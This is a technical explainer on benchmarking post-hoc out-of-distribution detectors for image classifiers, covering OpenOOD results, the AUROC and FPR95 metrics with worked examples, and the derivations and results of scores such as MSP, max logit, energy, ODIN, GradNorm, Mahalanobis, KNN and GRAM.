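# Benchmarking post-hoc out-of-distribution detectors, and why no single score wins everywhere

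## What a post-hoc detector does and how two detectors are compared

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, so an image that belongs to none of them still gets a label, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different distribution than the classifier's training data. Inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID). A post-hoc detector does this task after training has finished. It computes a score for each input from the frozen classifier and uses that score to flag inputs whose predicted labels should not be trusted. Researchers have proposed dozens of such detectors, and published comparisons disagree about which is best.

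### The classifier and the score

Most of the classifiers in this literature have the same basic structure. A deep network turns the image into a vector of activations, the penultimate features *h*. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer convolutional network on which researchers most often test detectors, *h* has 2,048 entries. The last layer multiplies *h* by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class to produce the logits, *z* = *Wh* + *b*, one raw number per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the classifier predicts the first class.

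These probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows, with no probability set aside for "none of these". A classifier can therefore be confident about an input that belongs to none of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

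A detector adds a score and a threshold to the classifier. The score *S*(*x*) assigns each image *x* a single number. If higher scores mean "more in-distribution", the detector accepts images whose scores reach the threshold and rejects the rest. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, known as maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is 0.936 in the example. Other scores use the logits, the penultimate features or gradients. The threshold is chosen separately from the score. A hospital and a photo-sorting app could use the same score with very different thresholds, because wrongly accepting an image has different consequences for each.

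Hendrycks and Gimpel presented MSP at a 2017 conference as a baseline for others to beat. Later methods did beat it, but often on test data that their developers had chosen. Yang, Wang and colleagues complained in *OpenOOD* (2022) that some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well, and that image preprocessing differed even between papers using the same benchmark. They responded by building a single codebase with over 30 methods and nine benchmarks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues extended it to about 40 methods and larger experiments in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). A public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), went online with that release. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also surveyed the test settings of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent choice of datasets, even after the first OpenOOD came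 out.

Post-hoc detectors are attractive mainly because they are easy to add. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, point out that they need no retraining, preserve the classifier's accuracy and require no earlier exposure to OOD data, which by definition is unseen before deployment. The last advantage applies more to training than to tuning, because many scores have adjustable settings, and Krumpl and colleagues adjust them on held-out images that include OOD ones. Accuracy can also drop if a detector alters the features and the software then predicts the label from the altered features. In the 2022 OpenOOD results on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy is 77.1% with MSP and 75.8% with ReAct, which clips unusually large activations. Taking the label from the unaltered network avoids this loss.

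Using a post-hoc detector instead of special training does not seem to make detection much worse, at least on large problems. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues got their best results from post-hoc scores on ordinarily trained networks. Methods that change the training did better on the small CIFAR datasets.

### Changed classes and changed appearance

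Most large-scale comparisons use ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training images. Its classes include zebra but not okapi, a relative of the giraffe that has striped legs. Suppose a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K is given three images: an ordinary photograph of a zebra, a charcoal sketch of a zebra and a photograph of an okapi.

The zebra photograph is ID. The sketch shows covariate shift because it belongs to a known class but looks different from the training images. The classifier may or may not recognise it. The okapi photograph shows semantic shift because it looks like any other wildlife picture, but its class was not in the training data. All 1,000 possible answers are wrong, and "zebra" is a plausible mistake. A sketch of an okapi would combine both shifts.

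Nearly everyone would agree that a detector should reject the okapi and accept the zebra photograph, at least when the classifier labels the zebra correctly, but opinions differ about the sketch. Zhang and colleagues count it as ID, reasoning that a blurry dog is still a dog. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) make the answer depend on whether the deployed classifier labels it correctly. Some of the studies reviewed in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) treat every covariate-shifted image as OOD.

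Near-OOD test sets contain new classes that resemble the training classes, as the okapi does, while far-OOD sets contain images that hardly resemble them, such as a close-up of cracked paint. Yang and colleagues define near-OOD images as differing from the training data only in class, and far-OOD images as also showing an obvious change of appearance. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, other small object photographs count as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, textures and scenery count as far-OOD. A detector can therefore do well on far-OOD data by reacting to style, even if it is poor at recognising new classes.

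This rule is hard to apply to ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the ImageNet test sets by how hard existing detectors found them. The near-OOD group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far-OOD group contains the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist, the Textures set, and OpenImage-O, a selection of varied web photographs. On ImageNet, "near" therefore roughly means "difficult for the detectors of 2023", so lower near-OOD results are to be expected. Krumpl and colleagues keep these two groups and add an extreme one, with digits and small pictures of clothing, and a synthetic one that tests for particular weaknesses such as sensor failures.

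### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 95 of every 100 inputs are ID, a detector that accepts everything is right 95% of the time without detecting a single OOD input. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For each possible threshold, the curve plots the share of inputs the detector correctly accepts, out of those it should accept, against the share it wrongly accepts, out of those it should reject. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen input the detector should accept scores higher than a randomly chosen input it should reject, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

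The other common measure, FPR95, uses a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of the inputs it should accept. FPR95 is the share of the inputs the detector should reject that it accepts at this threshold, so lower is better.

Both are easy to compute by hand. In the table, two invented detectors score the same 25 photographs, 20 of zebras and 5 of okapis.

| | Zebra scores (accept) | Okapi scores (reject) |
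|---|---|---|
| Detector A | every whole number from 99 down to 82, then 30 and 20 | 70, 60, 50, 40, 10 |
| Detector B | 99, 98, 97, 96, every whole number from 74 down to 60, then 15 | 90, 40, 30, 20, 10 |

Pairing each of the 20 zebras with each of the five okapis gives 100 pairs. Under detector A, the 18 high-scoring zebras score above all five okapis, which accounts for 90 pairs. The zebras at 30 and 20 each score above only the okapi at 10, which adds two more. The zebra therefore scores higher in 92 of the 100 pairs, an AUROC of 0.92. Under detector B, four zebras score above the okapi at 90, 19 score above each of the okapis at 40, 30 and 20, and all 20 score above the okapi at 10. That makes 81 pairs, an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and needs no threshold, so it can compare a detector that outputs a probability with one that outputs a distance or a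 gradient without converting either score.

For FPR95, each detector has to accept 19 of the 20 zebras. Detector A must lower its threshold to 30, which also admits four of the five okapis, for an FPR95 of 80%. Detector B accepts 19 zebras at a threshold of 60 and admits only the okapi at 90, for an FPR95 of 20%. B is therefore clearly better on FPR95, although A is clearly better on AUROC. A's two badly scored zebras lower its AUROC only slightly because AUROC counts all pairs, but one of them sets the threshold for FPR95. If the detectors had to accept only 18 zebras, or 90%, A's threshold would rise to 82 and it would admit no okapis, while B, at 61, would still admit one. Which detector is better on this measure depends on the operating point, which is set at 95% by convention.

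A false positive rate depends on which group counts as "positive", and the two OpenOOD papers chose differently: Yang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, because swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison intact, but it can change FPR95. With okapis as the positive group, the detector has to catch at least 95% of them, which here means all five, and the error is the share of zebras it wrongly rejects. Detector A then rejects 2 of the 20 zebras (10%) and detector B rejects 16 (80%), so the ranking reverses again, even though both versions of the metric are called FPR95.

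Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are OOD and that a detector has an FPR95 of 20%, with ID as the positive class. It catches 80 of the 100 OOD images but also rejects 495 ID images, so most of its alarms are false. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the area under the precision-recall curve alongside AUROC because it does depend on the proportion of OOD inputs. Most rankings of detectors still use AUROC, which is reasonable for comparing scores but is a poor guide to the workload a detector will create.

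### What a comparison has to settle

Published comparisons can name different winners even when they use the same measure and software and come from overlapping teams. KNN is a detector that measures how far an image's penultimate-layer features lie from their nearest neighbours among the training images. In the 2022 OpenOOD results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it had the highest near-OOD AUROC of all the post-hoc methods, 80.8%, against 69.3% for MSP. In the 2023 results for the same model and dataset, KNN scored 71.1% and MSP 76.0%. The most visible change between the two was in the test data. The 2023 version moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O from near-OOD to far-OOD and added SSB-hard and NINCO to near-OOD.

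Comparing detectors means choosing which scores to include, which inputs they should reject, which datasets and models to use, how to tune, and how to combine the results. Each choice can change the ranking. The choice of scores matters because a comparison can only rank the methods it includes. For example, ASH, which prunes and simplifies a network's later activations, leads the post-hoc methods on ImageNet-1K in the 2023 results but was not among the 35 methods compared in 2022.

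What the detector is meant to reject matters at least as much. MSP beats GradNorm, a score based on gradients, by 76.0% to 73.0% at separating near-OOD images from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues then added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the set that the detector should accept. Both percentages fell, and GradNorm came out ahead, 62.7% to 60.8%. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to detect both inputs from new distributions and the classifier's mistakes on ordinary test images, and a score that is good at one task may not be good at the other.

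ASH and ReAct were the two strongest post-hoc methods on ResNet-50 in the 2023 tests, but they lost much of their performance on vision transformers, a different family of networks. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski found that the metrics were unstable even across variations of the same convolutional architecture. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on the same data in different ways, and found no detector that was best in every case.

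Tuning a detector on the test images can give it an unfair advantage, and Zhang and colleagues found that several earlier papers had done this. Both versions of OpenOOD use separate validation images for tuning. Comparisons usually average many results into one ranking, which can hide disagreement among them. In the 2023 ImageNet-1K results, GradNorm trails MSP by three points on near-OOD data and leads it by five on far-OOD data. An equal average of the two groups puts GradNorm ahead, 81.6% to 80.6%, but MSP would be the better choice for someone whose unknown inputs will mostly be near-OOD.

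## Scores computed from the classifier's outputs and gradients

Some detectors need only the classifier's penultimate features *h*, logits *z* and probabilities *p*. Besides MSP, they include the maximum logit score (MLS), which is the largest logit, and the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. GradNorm, derived from a gradient, multiplies the size of the features by the unevenness of the probabilities. Each takes a few lines of code, and some algebra shows when they will rank inputs the same way.

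### Maximum softmax probability

For a classifier with *K* classes, where *k* runs over the classes,

MSP = maxₖ pₖ = exp(maxₖ zₖ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Training pushes the classifier to put high probability on the correct class, so one would expect the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to be high on images like the training images and lower elsewhere. Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed only that correctly classified inputs tend to have a higher MSP than misclassified or OOD inputs, even when all the values are high. They did not claim that the probability itself can be trusted.

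In their tests, a wide residual network, a type of convolutional network, had an average confidence of 80% on the CIFAR-10 test images it got wrong. Taken at face value, that number would be a poor warning of error. MSP still separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. It also separated the CIFAR test images from photographs of scenes, with AUROCs of 95% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for CIFAR-100.

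MSP did less well when the OOD inputs were closer to the training data. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and used the other five as OOD data, MSP's AUROC was 75%. With a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text, its AUROC for detecting words from weblogs was only 61%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still lists MSP as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat.

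### Maximum logit score

A long list of classes creates a problem for MSP. Many of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K look alike, so a clear photograph of a known class can leave the classifier undecided between two or three similar ones. The probability is then split among them and MSP falls, although nothing about the image is unfamiliar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit instead:

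MLS = maxₖ zₖ

Logits, unlike probabilities, do not have to add up to one, so a second plausible class can have a high logit without lowering the logit of the first.

They tested MLS on ResNet-50 networks. On one trained to recognise the 365 scene types in Places365, MLS raised the average AUROC over five OOD test sets from 76.0% to 85.8%. About half of that gain came from one set of computer-generated blobs, on which the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types missing from Places365, the test set closest to near-OOD data, it rose only from 61% to 64%. On a network trained on ImageNet-1K, MLS raised the AUROC from 80% to 87% on textures and from 79% to 83% on Places365 scenes, but lowered it by a point on the blobs.

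On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easier to tell apart, MSP and MLS performed almost equally, at 90.08% and 90.22%. The contrast fits the explanation about similar classes, but CIFAR-10 also has much smaller images.

A second experiment in the same paper supports this more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged the softmax probabilities of held-out images within each predicted class to get a typical pattern for that class, then scored a new image by how far its probabilities lay from the nearest pattern. With this method, called KL matching, an image that splits its probability between two commonly confused classes no longer looks out-of-distribution. KL matching did about as well as MLS. Its average AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 88.7%, against 87.2% for MLS, and both averaged 85.8% on Places365. Since KL matching uses only the probabilities, its success suggests that confusion between known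 classes was a large part of MSP's trouble.

The same thing happens within a single image when a network labels every pixel of a street scene. At the edge between two known objects, MSP drops because the probability is split between two classes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the largest logit can stay level across the edge as one class replaces the other. On real driving images with motorcycles, bicycles and trains as the unknown objects, MLS reached an AUROC of 92.6%, compared with 87.7% for MSP.

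One weakness of MLS is that the typical top logit can differ between classes, as Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) found in a network trained on CIFAR-10 in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A single threshold that rejects 5% of ID images overall then rejects more than 5% of some classes and less of others, so the number of false alarms changes with the mix of classes. They therefore set a separate threshold for each predicted class.

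### Energy score

The energy score uses every logit:

Energy = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, drew on energy-based models, which assign low energy to likely inputs and high energy to unlikely ones. They noticed that an energy can be computed for any classifier by taking the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator. The detector uses the negative of this energy as its score, so a higher score means more in-distribution.

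"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" describes the energy score as aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common similar images are in the training distribution. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. Adding 100 to every logit of an image raises its energy score by 100 but leaves its class probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. The loss therefore does not determine the overall level of the logits.

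Training tends to raise the energy scores of correctly classified training images. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class, *y*, and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. If we treat the logits as free variables, a small step changes the energy score by an amount proportional to p_y − Σₖ pₖ², which cannot be negative when *y* has the largest probability. This argument does not cover images from outside the training distribution, and only experiments can show how training changes their scores.

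The main experiment used a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and six OOD datasets. Energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% with MSP to 33.0%, and this 18-point improvement became the paper's headline result. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%. On two of the six datasets, house numbers and textures, FPR95 improved but AUROC fell, in the case of textures from 88.5% to 85.2%. Much of the advantage on CIFAR-10 was therefore specific to the 95% operating point. On CIFAR-100 the gains were more consistent across the two measures, with FPR95 falling from 80.4% to 73.6% and AUROC rising from 75.5% to 79.6%.

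Liu and colleagues found an advantage over MSP, but they did not include MLS in these comparisons, so their results don't show whether the advantage came from combining all the logits or just from avoiding softmax.

### Why MLS and energy rank together and MSP apart

Taking the logarithm of the MSP formula gives

log MSP = maxₖ zₖ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ) = MLS − energy

Energy therefore exceeds MLS by exactly −log MSP. The largest of *K* probabilities is never below 1/*K* and never above 1, so this gap lies between 0 and log *K*:

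MLS ≤ energy ≤ MLS + log K

Guarrera and colleagues give the same bounds and describe energy as a smooth approximation of the largest logit. The gap between the two is at most 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000, but it reaches that limit only when all of an image's logits are equal. When MSP is at least 0.5, the gap is at most 0.69. If top logits vary by several units from image to image, a gap of this size rarely changes how the images are ranked.

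Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image with an MSP of 1.0 and a house-number image with an MSP of 0.99. The images' energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. The energy score equals the largest logit minus the log of the MSP, so the largest logits must be about 11.2 and 7.1, and MLS separates the pair as well as energy does.

MLS and energy can still disagree when the probability is spread widely across classes. Logits of (6, 6, 6) give an MLS of 6 and an energy of 7.10, while logits of (6.5, 0, 0) give 6.5 and 6.50. Energy therefore ranks the first input higher even though the classifier is undecided on it, whereas MLS ranks it lower. With 1,000 classes there is more room for such cases, so the usual close agreement between the two scores is not guaranteed and needs checking on each model.

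MSP ranks differently because it depends on the difference between two scores that both tend to be high for familiar images. The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits and leaves only how far the top class is ahead of the rest. Liu and colleagues regard this as the flaw in MSP. Whether it is one depends on what the level of the logits reveals about an image, and on what the detector is for. A classifier with three classes is enough to see this:

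| | Logits (10, 9, 0) | Logits (5, 0, 0) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.731 | 0.987 | (5, 0, 0) |
| MLS | 10 | 5 | (10, 9, 0) |
| Energy | 10.31 | 5.01 | (10, 9, 0) |

Suppose the classes are husky, wolf and zebra. A clear photograph of a husky might produce the logits (10, 9, 0), with high values for both husky and wolf because the two look alike. An okapi might produce (0, 0, 5), because its striped legs weakly resemble a zebra's. A detector meant to find new classes should accept the husky and reject the okapi. MLS and energy rank the two images correctly, but MSP reverses them.

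But the same logits could come from two other pictures, one of a wolf that the classifier labels as a husky and one of a distant zebra that it labels correctly. A detector meant to catch wrong labels should reject the wolf before the zebra, and here MSP ranks them correctly. If the probabilities are accurate, a label with an MSP of 0.731 is wrong about 27% of the time and one with an MSP of 0.987 about 1% of the time. MLS and energy do not estimate this risk, and in later comparisons MSP did better at catching the classifier's own mistakes.

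The husky is also a favourable case for MLS because its top logit is high. Other difficult images of known classes may not have a high top logit. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) ran 20 post-hoc detectors, including all four discussed here, on 396 small classifiers, most of them trained with some wrong labels. They measured how well each score distinguished OOD images from correctly classified ID images and, separately, from misclassified ones. Most of the detectors confused the misclassified images with OOD images. Dropping softmax can correct the ranking of an image with two strong logits, but an ID image whose logits are all low will still score badly.

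### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Dividing all the logits by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax can also change the ranking. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. Researchers often use temperature scaling to make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy, but *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) used it for detection, with temperatures as high as 1,000.

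At such temperatures every probability is close to 1/*K*, and the small remaining differences depend almost entirely on the gap between the top logit and the average of the others. This gap is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 for (10, 9, 0) and 5 for (5, 0, 0), so the order from the table reverses. At *T* = 1,000 the MSP is 0.33455 for (10, 9, 0) and 0.33445 for (5, 0, 0). MSP at a very high temperature can therefore behave more like MLS than like ordinary MSP, although unlike MLS it does not change when a constant is added to every logit.

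Energy reacts to temperature in the opposite way. Its general form is *T* log Σₖ exp(zₖ/*T*), which at high temperatures approaches the average logit plus a constant. The average is a weak indicator of whether any one class fits the image, and Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature made energy worse at separating ID from OOD images. They recommend *T* = 1, so the temperature doesn't need tuning. In a different setting, where photographs can have several labels, Hendrycks and colleagues tested the average logit as a score and got an AUROC of 47.9%, compared with 90.9% for MLS.

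ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues built, combines a high temperature with a small change to the image. It computes how the softmax score responds to each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and scores the altered image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log MSP(x; T))

On the networks studied, a change of the same small size, ε, raised the scores of ID images more than those of most OOD images, which widened the gap between the two groups.

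ODIN reduced the FPR95 on small crops of ImageNet pictures from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet, another convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. It helped far less when the unfamiliar classes were of the same kind as the known ones. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD data, ODIN reduced the FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. On the ImageNet crops, it reduced the same network's FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7%.

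These figures also depend on tuning that a user may not be able to repeat. Liang and colleagues chose *T* and ε for each OOD dataset using 1,000 of its images and tested on the rest, although they report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) changed the search for ε so that it needs no OOD images. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, the untuned energy score had a slightly lower average FPR95 than ODIN, 33.0% against 35.7%.

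### GradNorm

ODIN uses a gradient to alter the image. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, used the size of a gradient as the score itself. They start from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In GradNorm it compares a uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/*K*, with the softmax output:

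D = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ − log K

*D* is zero when all classes are equally probable and grows as the probabilities become more uneven. GradNorm is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives of *D* with respect to the last layer's weights. Huang, Geng and Li expected this sum to be larger for ID images, because the classifier's predictions for them are usually further from uniform.

At temperature 1 the derivation takes three steps. Substituting log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) turns the divergence into

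D = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (1/K) Σₖ zₖ − log K

which is the energy score minus the average logit and a constant. Differentiating with respect to one logit gives

∂D/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1/K

Since zₖ = Σᵢ Wₖᵢhᵢ + bₖ, the derivative with respect to a single weight is (pₖ − 1/K)hᵢ. Adding up the absolute values over all the weights gives a product:

GradNorm = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) × (Σₖ |pₖ − 1/K|)

The first factor is the L1 norm of the features, the sum of their absolute values. The second measures how uneven the probabilities are. Neither requires backpropagation, the procedure for computing gradients during training. Although the score is derived from a gradient, it depends only on the features and the probabilities.

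In the three-class example, the second factor is 0.795 for (10, 9, 0) and 1.307 for (5, 0, 0), so the probabilities alone rank (5, 0, 0) higher, as MSP does. Suppose the features have an L1 norm of 20 for (10, 9, 0) and 10 for (5, 0, 0). GradNorm is then about 15.9 for (10, 9, 0) and 13.1 for (5, 0, 0), which ranks (10, 9, 0) higher, as MLS and energy do. If both norms were 10, the scores would be about 8.0 and 13.1, and GradNorm would agree with MSP. GradNorm ranks (10, 9, 0) higher when its feature norm is more than about 1.64 times that of (5, 0, 0).

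The feature norm has even more influence when there are many classes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes assigns a probability of 0.731 to one class, 0.269 to another, and almost nothing to the rest. The second factor is then 1.996, compared with 1.998 when a single class has all the probability. MSP is more than a quarter lower in the first case, but a 0.1% difference in the feature norm is enough to cancel the change in GradNorm. Like MLS, GradNorm on ImageNet-1K therefore hardly penalises an image for resembling two known classes. The second factor drops noticeably only when the probability is spread over many classes. For example, an even split over 100 of the 1,000 gives 1.8.

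Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet-1K, using iNaturalist, two collections of scenes, and textures as OOD data. They also tested each factor separately. The averages over the four datasets were:

| Score | FPR95 (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.96% | 79.29% |
| Energy | 71.03% | 82.74% |
| Feature norm alone | 71.00% | 74.65% |
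| Unevenness of probabilities alone | 73.18% | 81.66% |
| GradNorm (the product) | 54.70% | 86.31% |

Neither factor beats energy on AUROC, but their product clearly beats it on both measures. The two factors evidently make different errors, so an OOD image with confident probabilities may still have small features and receive a low score. When Huang and colleagues used gradients from the weights of all the layers, the FPR95 rose to 69.35%, so the version that reduces to a simple product was the best they found.

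GradNorm's advantage varied with the network. On a DenseNet-121, it reduced the average FPR95 from 51.3% with energy to 41.0%, but the AUROC was nearly the same, 88.1% against 87.3%. When Huang and colleagues made a 101-layer model three times as wide, GradNorm's AUROC fell from 84.6% to 78.9%. They concluded that GradNorm suits models of moderate size. All of these networks are convolutional, and tests on vision transformers came later.

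The four test sets also favoured detectors that do well on images very unlike the training data. Scenes and textures look very different from most ImageNet-1K photographs, which centre on an object, and OpenOOD's 2023 grouping also classes iNaturalist as far-OOD. GradNorm's formula suggests one possible reason why it trails MSP on OpenOOD's near-OOD images. An okapi photograph contains fur, legs and grass, which the network has learned to respond to, so its features may be about as large as those of a zebra photograph. The feature norm would then do little to separate the two, and with 1,000 classes the other factor is almost constant for any confident prediction. A detector for such images would have to use the direction of the feature vector as well as its size.

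## Scores that use internal features, and hybrid post-processors

Two images with very different penultimate features can produce the same logits, so a score computed from the logits alone cannot distinguish them. Some detectors therefore compare an image's features with those of the training images. Others, called hybrid post-processors, combine features with logits or alter the features before scoring. The original results for these methods date from 2018 to 2023 and come mostly from convolutional networks, so they do not establish how the methods rank today.

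### What the logits leave out

Suppose a classifier has three features and two classes, with logits z₁ = h₁ + h₃ and z₂ = h₂ + h₃. The features (4, 1, 1) and (5, 2, 0) both give the logits (5, 2). If the third feature is active in every training image, the zero in the second vector is a sign that the input is unfamiliar, but the logits don't reflect it.

Adding a vector *v* to the features leaves every logit unchanged if *Wv* = 0. The vectors that satisfy this condition form the null space of *W*. The last layer of ResNet-50 maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions.

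*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this lost information helps detection, using BiT, a variant of ResNet, trained on ImageNet-1K. The NuSA score, which is the share of the feature vector's length that lies outside the null space, separated ImageNet photographs from textures with an AUROC of 95.5%. KL matching, the best score based on logits or probabilities, reached 86.9%.

Some networks have no null space. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has 768 features for 1,000 classes, so its logits can preserve all the information in the features. But MSP and energy each reduce those logits to one number, so a score computed differently from the features can capture information they lose.

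### Distance to the training features

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector μ_c of each class *c* and a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how the features vary around their class means. The score is

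S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. If the features have a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.5 along another, a feature vector 2 units from the mean has a squared distance of 1 when it deviates along the first direction and 16 when it deviates along the second.

This score assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cluster and that all the clusters have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justified the assumption by showing that such a model gives the same formula for class probabilities as softmax. But other feature distributions can also give softmax probabilities, so the argument only shows that Gaussian features are compatible with a softmax classifier. As further support, Lee and colleagues labelled test images by the nearest class mean and matched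 the softmax classifier's accuracy.

The full detector adds two steps to the plain distance. It changes each image slightly to raise the score, as ODIN does, and it combines scores from several layers. With a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and scene photographs as OOD data, its FPR95 was 9.1%, compared with 54.4% for ODIN. This was the headline result in 2018, and much of the improvement came from the two added steps. With the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as OOD data, the plain distance had an FPR95 of 45.5%, worse than ODIN's 13.5%, while the full detector had 3.6%.

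The plain score needs labelled training images but has no settings to tune. The full version also requires choosing how much to change the input image and how much weight to give each layer. Lee and colleagues fitted these settings using images from the same OOD dataset they tested on. Neither version affects the predicted class, as long as the label comes from the original image.

Combining features from several layers may have hurt Mahalanobis on ImageNet-1K. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reported an average AUROC of only 55.5% for Mahalanobis on a ResNet-50 and attributed this to the difficulty of fitting Gaussians to so many classes. Wang and colleagues used only the penultimate features of BiT and got 86.6%, the best result among the existing methods they tested. When they added earlier layers, the average fell to 56%, a drop that the number of classes cannot explain because it stayed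 the same.

KNN drops the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide each feature vector by its length and store the results for the training images. The score of a new image is the negative distance from its normalised features to the *k*-th nearest stored vector:

S(x) = −‖ĥ − ĥ₍ₖ₎‖, where ĥ = h / ‖h‖

Normalisation removes the size of the feature vectors, on which GradNorm partly depends, and leaves only their direction. KNN assumes that an ID image's features point in nearly the same direction as those of at least *k* training images, and that an OOD image's features do not. The clusters of training features can have any shape.

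Sun, Ming and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption statistically and rejected it for every class. With thousands of images per class, such a test can reject even distributions that are close enough to Gaussian in practice, so the detection results matter more. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, KNN had an average FPR95 of 29.2% over five OOD datasets, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis and 38.0% for energy. Mahalanobis had a lower FPR95 than KNN on three of the five, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two, both collections of scenes.

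In the main result, on ImageNet-1K, KNN's FPR95 was 24.77 percentage points lower than that of a Mahalanobis-based detector on the same network. Sun, Ming and colleagues had trained that network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, so the result does not directly apply to an ordinary classifier.

KNN does not change the predicted class, but it needs the training images and a value for *k*. Sun, Ming and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. KNN can also need a lot of storage. At four bytes per number, storing 2,048 features for each of 1.2 million ImageNet images takes about 10 gigabytes.

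### GRAM: correlations across layers

Earlier layers of a convolutional network contain information that may be lost by the penultimate layer. Each layer has many channels, each a grid of activations covering the image. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, check whether pairs of channels are active in the same places about as much as they were for training images of the predicted class.

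For every pair of channels in a layer, GRAM multiplies the two activations at each position and adds up the products. These sums form a Gram matrix. GRAM repeats the calculation with the activations raised to powers up to 10, which gives more weight to the strongest activations, and takes the corresponding root of each sum to keep the values on a similar scale.

For each class, the detector then records the lowest and highest value of every entry among the training images assigned to that class. It penalises a new image only for values outside the range of its predicted class. If the range is 2 to 10, a value of 7 adds nothing, a value of 12 adds (12 − 10)/10 = 0.2, and a value of 1 adds (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. GRAM adds up these deviations within each layer, divides by the layer's average deviation on held-out ID images, and sums over the layers. The score is the negative of this total.

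GRAM assumes that an unfamiliar image will produce unusual combinations of channel activations even when the classifier is confident. It needs training images and some held-out ID images, but Sastry and Oore used the same powers throughout and did no tuning on OOD data. The predicted class determines which ranges are used, and GRAM does not change that prediction.

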